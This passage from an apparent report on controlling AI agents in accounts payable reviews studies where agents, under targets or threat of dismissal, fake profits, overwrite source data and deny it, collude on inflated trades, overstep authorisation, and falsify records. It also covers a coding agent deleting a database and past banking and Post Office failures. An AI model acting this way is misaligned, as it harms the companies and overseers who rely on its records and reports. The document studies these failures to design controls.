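In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found practically no drift over 30 steps in any of the 2025 models they tested. They then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps. Each newer model took over for ten more steps, with the full history in view. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

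This resembles a chain of agents more closely than the original test did, because a later agent often receives a record of what an earlier one did. The effect was weaker in a second setting, a hospital emergency queue, where most models recovered fully. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Accounts payable involves elements of both tasks, so a company would have to test its own hand-offs.

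### Rules that disappear from a summary

A long-running agent builds up more history than its model can handle, so the surrounding software replaces older messages with a summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether rules survive this replacement. Each agent received a rule, worked through a series of harmless tasks, and then got a request that would break the rule. One of the nine rules was a $100 limit on purchases.

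With the full history, none of the seven models broke a rule. When the history was summarized, they broke rules in 30% of cases, and the violation rate for the purchase limit rose by 43 percentage points. Violations increased far more for company-specific rules than for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, which models tend to follow without a reminder. Most accounting rules are company-specific, and a model cannot learn from its training that, for example, a particular company requires a second approval above $50,000.

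The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. An agent running on GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of attempts when GLM had written the summary and in 53% when DeepSeek had. A DeepSeek agent broke it in 93% of attempts with its own summary and in 13% with GLM's. Each figure comes from only 15 attempts. A company that tests only its payment agent could miss the problem, which may lie in an earlier agent that summarizes the file.

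Chen found no loss when the rule was in the system prompt, which the software did not summarise. Copying the rule back in after every summary also reduced violations to zero in the main tests. Enforcing a payment limit in code outside the model is safer still.

### Loss of coherence in simulated businesses

Early agents sometimes lost track of what they were doing during long tasks. In one run of *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation of a vending machine business, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered when they had not arrived. After failing to stock the machine, it tried to contact a support team that did not exist and declared the business closed, all within about 18 simulated days. A three-way match should catch the first mistake.

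Newer agents last longer, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor test that runs for a full simulated year, with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 earned more than any rival in that test, partly by avoiding refunds and coordinating prices. In a competitive version, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that individual scores are noisy because a model also writes the suppliers' replies.

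Agents still struggle with long financial tasks. In Han, Qian and colleagues' *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), 11 models had to allocate a company's resources under uncertainty, and only 16% of runs lasted to the end. But the vending results suggest that as agents get better at staying on task, how they reach their targets becomes the larger worry.

### Breaking a rule to reach a target

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, tested four models from 2025 in a role close to that of a reporting agent. Each model read a company's raw financial files, calculated its results and reported them to the board. The company made a profit for two years and then a loss for three. The system prompt warned that consecutive losses would lead to the agent's dismissal, and the agent also knew its work might not be fully monitored.

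All the reports for the profitable years were correct. Of the 60 reports for the loss-making years, 31 showed a false profit, and agents overwrote the source data 23 times. When the researchers later asked about the changes, three of the four models denied making them, even when shown the evidence. A reviewer who repeats the calculation from the altered files would get the agent's false figure, so the originals need to be stored where the agent cannot edit them.

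A demanding target can lead agents to break rules even without an artificial threat of dismissal. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) ran eight models through 30 periods of simulated work. The target rose after every ten periods in one version and stayed fixed in a control version. In the portfolio task, agents had to stay under a cap on any single holding. With a fixed target, none exceeded the cap. With rising targets, none exceeded it in the first ten periods, but the average violation rate was 87.5% in the next ten, once no permitted trade could meet the target.

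The jump was sudden because the target moved in steps, as quarterly targets do. A controller watching for a slow rise in violations would see nothing until most decisions were already breaking the rule. Behaviour in one task did not reliably predict behaviour in another. GPT-5.4 broke the holding cap every time after the target rose, but never paid below the minimum wage in a similar test on labour costs. In a third task, on pricing, rising targets made almost no difference.

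Much newer models behave this way too. In Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues' *CoffeeBench* (2026), a joint project of the AI company Sakana AI and the audit firm KPMG AZSA, agents run competing coffee roasters in a simulated supply chain. The researchers saw no misconduct when the agents had no revenue target. They then told both roasters to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days, more than any model had managed before, or be replaced.

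GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed that the two firms sell each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 per kg, about 60 times the market price. Each could then book $30,000 of revenue although neither was better off. Whether the inflated trades went ahead depended on the rival:

| Model running the rival roaster | Runs with inflated trades, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
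| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 |

A second agent can therefore act as a check, but only if it will refuse, and two copies of one model may agree too easily. Accounting rules helped only partly. Inflated trades became rare when the target was net income and the simulation wrote down overpriced stock at the end of the period, but two GPT-6 Astra agents got around the write-down by influencing the market price it used, then trading at the highest price it allowed.

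In contrast, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no detectable increase in misleading messages from agents whose revenue was falling. But its results were consistent with anything from a large decrease in the odds of a misleading message to more than a doubling. Falling revenue is also a milder form of pressure than a fixed target with a threat attached.

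Agents sometimes exceed their authority simply to do a better job. An agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for background. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on 648 tasks with such shortcuts, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took one in 57% of runs. On 86% of the tasks the researchers analysed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the shortcut was seldom necessary. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks on which trial models had already taken a shortcut. In a finance department, an agent might similarly overstep by opening individual salary records to explain a payroll variance.

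### New models and new prompts

An upgrade can make an agent more skilled but less reliable about following rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests models in 40 scenarios where honest work misses a performance target. In one, an agent has to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model called the ineligible patients' test results "data entry errors" and overwrote them. An agent processing invoices could likewise change a date and claim it was correcting a data entry error.

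Across 12 models, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Li and colleagues also compared nine models with their predecessors. The rate fell in five families and rose in four, but the only changes clearly larger than chance were increases, from 6.3% in GPT-5.1 to 21.2% in GPT-5.5 and from 40.0% in Grok 4.1 to 62.8% in Grok 4.20.

Prompts also affect how agents behave. In two scenarios with nearly the same statistical task, models falsified results in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. A seemingly harmless prompt edit, such as describing the agent as a "close accelerator" instead of a "reconciliation reviewer", could therefore change what the agent does.

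A new prompt may also fail to take effect. When Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept following the old goal. A company that changes an accounting policy should probably start its agents with a clean history, not just edit their instructions.

### A matching tolerance raised from 1% to 3%

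Thresholds are easier to change than models, and a small change can affect thousands of payments. Take a company with 20,000 invoices and an average order of $5,000, or $100 million in total. Its matching agent passes any invoice up to 1% above the order and sends the rest to a clerk. Suppose 1,000 invoices are between 1% and 3% too high and another 600 are more than 3% too high. Someone raises the tolerance to 3%:

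| | 1% tolerance | 3% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices that pass automatically | 18,400 | 19,400 |
| Invoices sent to a clerk | 1,600 | 600 |
| Highest amount that passes for the $120,000 licence | $121,200 | $123,600 |
| Total overbilling that could pass if every supplier billed up to the limit | $1 million | $3 million |

The change raises the automatic match rate from 92% to 97%, which looks like progress on a dashboard. If the 1,000 newly passed invoices are 2% too high on average, the company pays $100,000 more than the amount on its orders. Some of the excess will be legitimate, such as freight. At ten minutes per invoice and $45 an hour, the clerks' time saved is worth about $7,500, so the change saves money only if the clerks would have recovered less than 7.5% of the excess. Suppliers may also learn the new limit and bill closer to it.

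Any of the three problems could have caused the new tolerance. A manager may have changed the setting, which is a configuration change. An agent whose target was a high match rate may have changed it, if it had permission to. Or nobody may have changed the setting, and the agent began accepting differences of 2% and then 3% because it had seen similar invoices go through.

Later agents are unlikely to notice. The payment agent receives the status "matched", which is the same at either tolerance. The bank reconciliation agrees because the payment equals the invoice. If another agent prepares next year's order from this year's invoice, the overcharge becomes part of the agreed price. After five renewals, a supplier that adds 2.5% each time would be charging about $135,800 for the $120,000 licence, 13% more, and none of its invoices would have been flagged.

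Once the company has paid a thousand invoices under the relaxed tolerance, that tolerance works as a policy, although nobody may have approved it as one. An agent that looks up how the company treats a 2.5% difference will find those paid invoices. To prevent this, the matching agent can pass on the difference in dollars, the tolerance it used and the name of the person who approved that tolerance. The next order should take its price from the contract, not from the last payment.

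### Ordinary error or poor instructions

A sceptic could say that none of this needs a special name, because it all comes from agents making mistakes and companies giving them vague or contradictory instructions.

Ordinary error doesn't explain the strongest results well. Random mistakes should make a company's results look worse about as often as better, and they should occur whether or not there is a target to meet. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, every report was either correct or showed a false profit, and the false ones appeared only in loss-making years. The fixed-target control used by Ling and colleagues is also evidence against ordinary error, because the same agents kept to the cap when the target was reachable.

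Poor specification explains more of these departures. Under the coffee roasters' prompt, only revenue mattered and the agent could choose its own method. When Sugiura and colleagues added one sentence, either warning of an external audit or prohibiting sales without substance, the inflated trades between GPT-6 Astra agents stopped in all three runs, but average revenue fell from about $34,500 to $17,300, below the target.

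But clear rules were not always enough. Li and colleagues stated the ethical and legal limits in the system prompt of their scenarios. When they later asked the models to judge their own runs, the models labelled 247 of the 298 violations as unethical. A simple warning had only a limited effect on the reporting agents that faced dismissal. Unclear instructions make violations more likely, but models also respond differently to the same instructions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused the circular trades under the same loose prompt that other models exploited.

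A company that finds a plug entry can look for the cause by running the task again in a test copy, changing one thing at a time:

| Change in the rerun | Likely cause if the plug disappears |
|---|---|
| Give the agent a clean history and its full instructions | Goal drift, or a rule lost in a summary |
| Remove the deadline and the zero-difference target | Target gaming |
| Restore the earlier model, prompt and threshold | Configuration change |
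| State that the agent may leave a difference open and miss the deadline | Poor specification |
| Change nothing | Ordinary error, especially if other runs err in both directions |

Each version needs several runs because agents' behavior varies by chance. More than one change may remove the plug. If a clearer rule and a softer target each remove it, the company can make either change, though the rule is usually easier to change.

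### Detecting a change in behaviour

The basic tool is a fixed test set of past invoices and reconciliations with known answers, which the company reruns after every change to a model, prompt or threshold. It should include invoices just above the tolerance and reconciliations with a difference that no document explains, where the right answer is to leave the item open. Some tests should start from a long history full of bad precedents, since an agent may behave well only when its history is clean.

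Small test sets give limited assurance. On 200 invoices, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% means eight errors instead of four, which could be chance. Li and colleagues calculate that Claude Opus 4.7's perfect record in 40 scenarios is still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 9%. Menon and colleagues saw some agents remark that they might be in a test, so good results may not carry over fully to live work.

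Version records, which auditors know as part of change control, let reviewers trace a change once someone notices it. Each entry should include the model version, the prompt, the thresholds and any summary the agent worked from. If the match rate jumps on 3 March and the tolerance changed on 2 March, the explanation takes minutes to find. If nothing in the configuration changed, goal drift or target gaming becomes more likely.

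The company can also compare each agent's stated purpose with the entries it posts. Cao and colleagues detected overstepping with a simple rule that checked each tool call against a list of calls the task did not authorise. For a reconciliation agent, code could flag any entry to an expense account that has no source document, or any entry that equals the remaining difference and was posted just before the deadline. These checks don't depend on the agent's report of what it did.

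Asking the agent is a less reliable check. It helped in the trading simulation, where agents that had drifted from their goal often named the wrong one when asked. But the reporting agents that faked profits mostly denied it, so an honest-sounding answer is weak evidence that an agent has not gamed its target.

Management should test a new target before it takes effect. For example, to shorten the close from five days to three, it can run last quarter's books through a test copy of the agents with the three-day deadline and count the entries that lack support.

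## Documented failures of automated financial processes

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments. Failures of older software can show how faults travel through live financial systems, because regulators, courts and a public inquiry have examined some of them in detail. None of the next four cases involved a language model or an attacker, but in each one a person or program passed work to another, and a fault got past at least one check.

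### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a program it had stopped using nine years earlier sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reconstructs the events. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

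The fault was in a router, software that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to trading venues. One of the router's old functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the code without testing whether Power Peg would still stop.

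In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched on old code called Power Peg. This was safe only if Knight replaced the old code on all eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

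On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which sent orders without stopping. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

The flag was valid and would have passed a format check, but it had a different meaning on the eighth server. A chain of agents can have the same problem if, for example, one agent uses "matched" for amounts within 1% of the order and another uses it for amounts within 3%.

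Knight had several safeguards that could have limited the damage:

| Safeguard | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Automated emails | Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, 97 emails reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
| Record of completed orders | Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this on to the router |
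| Price limit | It did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction |
| $2 million limit on the account that collected the unmatched trades | Knight had not linked the limit to an automatic stop |
| Risk monitoring screen | It gave no alerts and did not show the limits, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy |

Knight's router kept trading for 45 minutes, although senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technology team looked for the cause while the router was still running. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

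Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million per second, so an automatic stop at a $2 million limit would have triggered almost immediately.

The failed fix is a warning for companies that run agents. Restoring the previous model or prompt when an agent misbehaves after an upgrade can also fail, because other agents or the accounting system may have changed since that version last ran. It is safer to stop the agent first and try the old version in a test copy.

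Knight had also missed an earlier chance to find the gap in its controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but didn't broadly check whether other systems could send erroneous orders. Its first assessment under a new rule on market access mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which can't reveal missing ones. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule, according to a press release from the SEC (2013).

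### Three approvals for Citibank's Revlon payment

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan that a group of lenders had made to Revlon, a cosmetics company. On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them about $894 million of its own money, the full principal still outstanding. *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, describes how this happened.

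Five lenders were moving to a different Revlon loan that day. The easiest way to process the move in Citibank's software, Flexcube, was to enter a repayment of the entire loan and direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal account meant to keep the money inside the bank. By default, Flexcube sent payments out of the bank. To override this for the principal, an employee had to enter the wash account in three fields, PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND. This requirement was in Citibank's manual, but the employee who set up the payment filled in only PRINCIPAL.

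Citibank required three people to approve such a payment: a "maker" who entered it, a "checker" who verified it and a senior "approver". All three wrongly believed that filling in the PRINCIPAL field was enough, so the two reviewers could check the screen carefully and still approve the payment.

Before releasing the payment, the checker saw a warning: "Funds will be sent out of the bank. Do you want to continue?" The warning didn't help, because the interest was supposed to leave the bank. If the warning had shown the amount, about $902 million, the checker would have had a good reason to stop.

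At about 5:30 p.m., shortly before the payments went out, Citibank sent the lenders notices of the interest they would receive. One lender's notice listed $29,544.59, but the bank then sent that lender $3,411,436.99. A program that compared the notices with the pending payments could have blocked the transfer without any knowledge of wash accounts. An accounts payable department could run the same check using the remittance advice, the notice to a supplier that lists the invoices a payment covers. If the advice for the software licence lists $120,000 and the payment file has a different amount, the department should hold the payment.

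The checker found the error at about 9:00 the next morning, roughly 15 hours after the release, during a routine comparison of the previous day's debits and credits. At first, staff thought the software was broken, and one email warned colleagues that the wash account did not work. Later that day they traced the problem to the two missing fields. Citibank began asking for the money back at about 2:25 p.m.

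Some lenders agreed to return about $385 million, but many others refused and kept more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). Revlon was in serious financial trouble, and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value, so the lenders had received far more than they could have sold the loan for. In February 2021, the trial court ruled that they could keep the money. The payments matched to the penny what Revlon owed, and the court found it reasonable for the lenders to assume that they were deliberate.

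The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned that ruling 19 months later in *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022). It held that the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment, because the loan was not due for another three years. Citibank's reconciliation had worked, but it ran after the money had left, and the bank spent two years in court over more than half of it.

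### The $81 trillion credit

Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, made an even larger error in April 2024, but this time no money left the bank. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025) carries the Financial Times' account, which draws on an internal document and people familiar with the event. No regulator or court has published a reconstruction like those for Knight and Revlon, so the details are less certain.

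In mid-March, a sanctions filter blocked four payments, totalling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Citi soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in the system. The technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but did not. A second person assigned to check the entry also missed the error.

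Citi processed the entry at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes later, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, and Citi reversed the credit after several more hours. It lost no money but reported the incident to two regulators.

In a statement quoted in *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025), Citi confirmed an input error between two of its own ledger accounts but did not confirm the amount. It said that its preventive controls would have stopped any money from leaving and that a payment of that size was impossible anyway. That is plausible, since $81 trillion is many times the total assets of any bank. But for the same reason, a simple limit on the amount field would probably have stopped the entry before it reached the ledger.

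Citi said the episode showed why it should replace manual processes and automate controls. An automatic limit would have helped, but the employee was typing the payment by hand only because the automated process had got stuck. Items will also get stuck in chains of agents, and the people or agents that handle them may use a route with fewer checks. For example, if the payment agent can't process the $120,000 licence and someone enters the payment directly at the bank, the check against the supplier master file may never run. A company should apply its most important limits at the point where money leaves or an entry reaches the ledger, so that they cover every route.

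In both Citi cases, the reviewers of the entry missed the error, and someone found it by looking at balances or cash movements. An error that is easy to overlook on an entry screen can cause an obvious discrepancy in these figures. Checking these figures works less well for small errors, such as the misclassified licence.

### False shortfalls at the Post Office

Knight and Citi found their own errors within a day. At the UK Post Office, errors in an accounting system continued for years, and the company held the people who ran its branches responsible for the resulting shortfalls.

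The Post Office began introducing Horizon, a till and accounting system supplied and maintained by Fujitsu, in late 1999. Subpostmasters, who run branches under contract, used it to produce their accounts. In 2019, the High Court of Justice ruled on a claim by Alan Bates and other subpostmasters that Horizon had caused many of the shortfalls in those accounts. Its *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019) examines 29 alleged bugs, errors and defects. The experts for the two sides agreed that there was strong evidence that at least 12 of them had caused lasting errors in branch accounts.

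One bug, which mainly appeared between August and October 2010, worked like this:

1. A branch had an unexplained difference in its accounts at the end of a trading period.
2. The subpostmaster began to close the period, cancelled, and then closed it in the same session.
3. The difference disappeared from the branch's screen but stayed in the central records.

Horizon gave no explicit warning on the final report, so a subpostmaster could believe that the accounts balanced while the Post Office's records still showed a difference. The bug affected about 60 branches. Fujitsu had a fix ready within about a month of a subpostmaster's call about a £109 discrepancy, and the Post Office corrected the affected accounts. But as far as the judge knew, the Post Office had not acknowledged the bug before July 2016, almost six years later.

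The judge found that the effects of another bug lasted much longer, from 2000 to 2010. When a subpostmaster moved cash between two positions in a branch, a failure to copy data between parts of the system could cause a discrepancy. In February 2006, a Fujitsu employee wrote that the underlying problem had "been around for years" and affected several sites in most weeks. As far as the judge could see, nobody had told the subpostmasters about the problem.

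According to the High Court of Justice's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), some bugs in the Post Office's accounting system lasted for months and others for years, and several had no effect on branch accounts. One important bug, known as the Dalmellington bug, had effects from 2010 to 2015. The *Second joint statement of Jason Coyne and Dr Robert Worden* reports that it occurred 112 times at 88 branches. Coyne, the subpostmasters' expert, said the investigations at the time suggested that it was detected slowly. Worden, the Post Office's expert, replied that the Post Office had a well-tested process for finding and correcting such errors.

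Worden was partly right, because reconciliation did find and correct some of the errors, but a correction process protects people only if someone is willing to consider that the software might be wrong. Comparing complaints also helps, because a type of shortfall that can look like theft or carelessness at one branch suggests a common cause when it appears at 88. Coyne criticised Fujitsu for failing for years to make that link for the cash transfer bug. A company that uses agents can keep all disputed entries in one register, sorted by agent and type of error, so that a controller sees the pattern even if each clerk or supplier reports only one problem.

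Under English law, courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. A subpostmaster accused of causing a shortfall therefore needed evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu held the technical records that could provide it.

In the Post Office Horizon scandal, about 10,000 people faced false claims of shortfalls, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of subpostmasters, according to *'Wholly unacceptable' behaviour from Post Office and Fujitsu allowed Horizon IT Scandal* (Boad, 2025). Some people had to answer for small sums, while others went to prison, according to *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports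 the inquiry's conclusion that senior people at the Post Office should have known that Horizon was faulty but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The inquiry's first volume covers the human impact and compensation, and the inquiry plans to publish the remaining volumes together.

A company can make the same mistake on a smaller scale by treating an agent's entry as proof. Suppose an agent records that a warehouse worker confirmed a delivery, but the worker denies it. Someone should look for the original confirmation before deciding whether the entry is correct, and the worker should be able to see the agent's log. Otherwise the worker, like the subpostmasters, would have to disprove a record without access to the evidence.

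### Incidents with language-model agents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, reported that a language-model coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion and apologised. The database held business contacts, not accounting records, but an agent with similar access to a ledger or supplier master file could do similar damage.

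Detailed public accounts of AI agents damaging a company's books appear to be rare. This is only weak evidence that it seldom happens, because even very large errors by people and ordinary software often stay private. The Irish Times article reports that Citi had 10 "near misses" of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023. A near miss is a payment or credit for the wrong amount that the bank recovers. Banks don't have to report these to regulators, so nobody has complete figures. The article describes only one of Citi's 23 near misses, the $81 trillion credit, and was published ten months after it happened.

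As a rough illustration, suppose each incident has a 1 in 23 chance of becoming public. There would then be about an even chance that none of fifteen incidents became public ((22/23)¹⁵ = 51%). Accounting errors are probably even less likely to become public, since most involve far less than $1 billion. If an agent charges the whole licence to December and a controller notices in February, the company can post a correcting entry, and nobody outside the company will hear about it.

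Companies may also misidentify the cause of an error. Citibank's staff first blamed the software for a human error, and the Post Office made the opposite mistake when its software was at fault. A company without good logs could make either mistake when an agent and a clerk have both worked on an entry. If it records an agent's error as the clerk's, a count of agent failures will omit the incident.

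Agents have also had fewer opportunities to cause harm. Few finance leaders in Deloitte's 2025 survey had fully integrated agents, and many still only prepare drafts for a person to approve. The short list of known incidents therefore doesn't show whether agents are safer or more dangerous than the systems they replace.

### What carries over to chains of agents

The four older cases compare as follows:

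| Case | Where the fault began | Check that failed | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | A technician missed one of eight servers | Staff did not act on warning emails, and the limits had no automatic stop | Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes |
| Citibank and Revlon, 2020 | An employee left two fields unset | Two reviewers shared the employee's misunderstanding | Reconciliation found the error after about 15 hours, but the money had gone |
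| Citigroup's $81 trillion credit, 2024 | An employee left extra zeros in an amount field | A second person missed them | A third employee noticed the balances after 90 minutes |
| Post Office Horizon, from 1999 | Software bugs created false differences | The Post Office treated Horizon's figures as reliable | Fujitsu fixed individual bugs, and the 2019 judgment established that Horizon had been at fault |

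The cases show how failures can develop, but not how often they happen. They became public because the amounts were huge, a dispute reached court or someone told a journalist. Knight's losses also depended on a stock market that accepted its orders within seconds. An accounts payable chain works more slowly, and the account balance and any payment limits at the bank cap its losses.

AI agents are likely to share misunderstandings, as Citibank's three employees did about one field. Several agents that run on the same model may, for example, misread a contract in the same way. An automatic stop is also still necessary with agents, especially if they release payments overnight when nobody is watching.

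The older systems differed from AI agents mainly in that they followed fixed rules. Power Peg failed in the same way every time the flag activated it, and Fujitsu could trace one Horizon bug to a particular sequence of button presses. An agent may process an invoice wrongly, then process it correctly when an investigator repeats the task, so a successful rerun doesn't show that the agent was right the first time. Investigators need a record of the original run, including the documents and instructions the agent received.

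Agents could also prevent some of these failures. An agent that monitored Knight's mailbox might have connected the 97 identical error messages with the new code, and one that checked Citi's entry might have flagged an $81 trillion credit for a $280 payment. But models in the *FinBalance* tests often missed simple errors in invoice totals, so an agent is a poor substitute for a fixed limit in code.

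An agent can also do things that Flexcube and Horizon could not. If a payment gets stuck, an agent with enough access may find a backup screen and use it without asking anyone. It can write a convincing explanation for a wrong entry. Horizon only produced figures, and people went to prison because others believed those figures. A false shortfall with a fluent account of how a clerk caused it could be even harder to challenge.

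## Segregation of duties when agents prepare and approve

Companies limit what one dishonest or careless employee can do by dividing the work on each payment among several people. The classical rule separates four duties: authorisation (approving a transaction), custody (controlling the money or goods), recording the transaction in the books, and reconciliation. A clerk who both records invoices and releases payments can invent a bill and pay it. If the same clerk also reconciles the bank account, nobody else may ever look at the payment.

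Payables departments often set out the rule as a conflict matrix. Each cell below gives the harm that one party could do by holding both duties, and a dash marks a pair that offers little opportunity by itself:

| | Approve order | Confirm receipt | Post invoice | Release payment | Reconcile bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Edit supplier file** | Buy from an invented supplier | – | Book a bill from an invented supplier | Divert a payment | Hide a diverted payment |
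| **Approve order** | | Order goods that never arrive | Accept an inflated bill | Buy and pay without review | – |
| **Confirm receipt** | | | Book an undelivered order | Pay for an undelivered order | – |
| **Post invoice** | | | | Pay an invented bill | Disguise a payment in the books |
| **Release payment** | | | | | Take money and hide it |

Under segregation of duties, a fraud needs two people to agree and an error needs two people to miss it. These protections depend on the two people having separate interests and judgement, but two agents may have neither, even if they have different names.

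### From job titles to single invoices

In 1987, the computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson turned these bookkeeping habits into a model of computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military systems were mainly designed to keep secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that companies care more about integrity, meaning that nobody can change the data improperly.

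In their model, users can change important data only through approved programs that keep it consistent. For example, a clerk posts an invoice through a screen that requires debits to equal credits, and cannot edit a balance directly. The system also keeps a list of permitted combinations of user, program and data, and refuses all others. Someone has to certify that the programs work and that the list separates conflicting duties, and whoever certifies a program may not run it. Programs that receive material from outside, such as an invoice, must either turn it into valid data or reject it.

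The simplest way to separate duties is by role, which is called static separation. Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), use invoices to explain why companies rarely work that way. Under static separation, only clerks enter invoices, only purchasing officers verify them and only supervisors authorise payment. In practice, a purchasing officer with nothing else to do will help enter a backlog, and that is safe as long as someone else verifies those particular invoices. Dynamic separation allows this by applying the rule to each transaction. Nash and Poland propose the following procedure:

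1. Each user has a list of permitted types of action.
2. Each invoice carries a label with a slot for every type of action, initially marked "not permitted" or "not yet executed".
3. When a user completes an action, the system writes that user's identity in the slot.
4. Before the next action, the system checks that the user may perform it, that the invoice allows it and that the user's identity is in no other slot.
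5. If someone changes the invoice in a way that invalidates an earlier action, the system resets that slot, and a user has to repeat the action.

The last step matters for agents because they can alter a record after another agent has approved it. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, includes a stricter version for programs that agents write. No party both writes and runs a program, and each approval specifies the program's exact bytes. A payment system could do the same by tying each approval to a digital fingerprint of the payment batch, so that changing one account number would cancel the approval.

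Nash and Poland also noticed that strict rules fail when too few authorised people are in the office, such as at lunchtime. If the only one present has already handled an invoice, staff will use a colleague's password to keep work moving. Nash and Poland propose letting another authorised person redo the earlier step and take over responsibility for it.

### Several accounts, one author

Agents fit this model badly, partly because a company can't certify them in the same sense as a posting screen. The screen follows the same rules every time, whereas an agent may code the same invoice differently on two days. The company can still certify the code that checks the agent's output.

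The other difficulty is that segregation of duties relies on each user name standing for one person who chose to act. A company may instead give all its agents one service account, so the purchasing, ledger and payment systems record the same name and a check for conflicts has no separate identities to compare. An agent may also act with employees' access rights. If it uses a manager's rights to approve an order and a treasurer's rights to pay for it, the logs show two people, although neither may have looked at the transaction.

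The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Back to the Future* that sharing credentials with agents leaves gaps in accountability, particularly for financial transactions, where a company must be able to prove who did what. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the person or system that operates it. Even when agents have separate identities, a person with few rights can get a trusted agent to do something they could not do themselves, which security specialists call the confused deputy problem. TechInformed reports that the logs may then look legitimate because the action ran under the agent's own identity.

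Suppose a company has decided not to renew its $120,000 software licence, but the supplier sends a renewal invoice anyway. Separate agents work in the ledger, purchasing and payment systems. The orchestrator has instructions to clear every blocked invoice by the end of the month.

| System | What the agent does | Why the system allows it | Source of the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Drafts the invoice and reports that no order exists | The agent may draft invoices | The supplier's invoice |
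| Purchasing | Raises and approves an order for $120,000 | It uses the rights of a manager with a $150,000 limit | The invoice |
| Purchasing | Confirms that staff can use the software | It uses the rights of the software's administrator | The invoice |
| Ledger | Matches the three documents and posts the invoice | The documents agree | The invoice and two records based on it |
| Payment | Sends $120,000 to the supplier | The invoice matches, and the account is in the supplier master file | The ledger |

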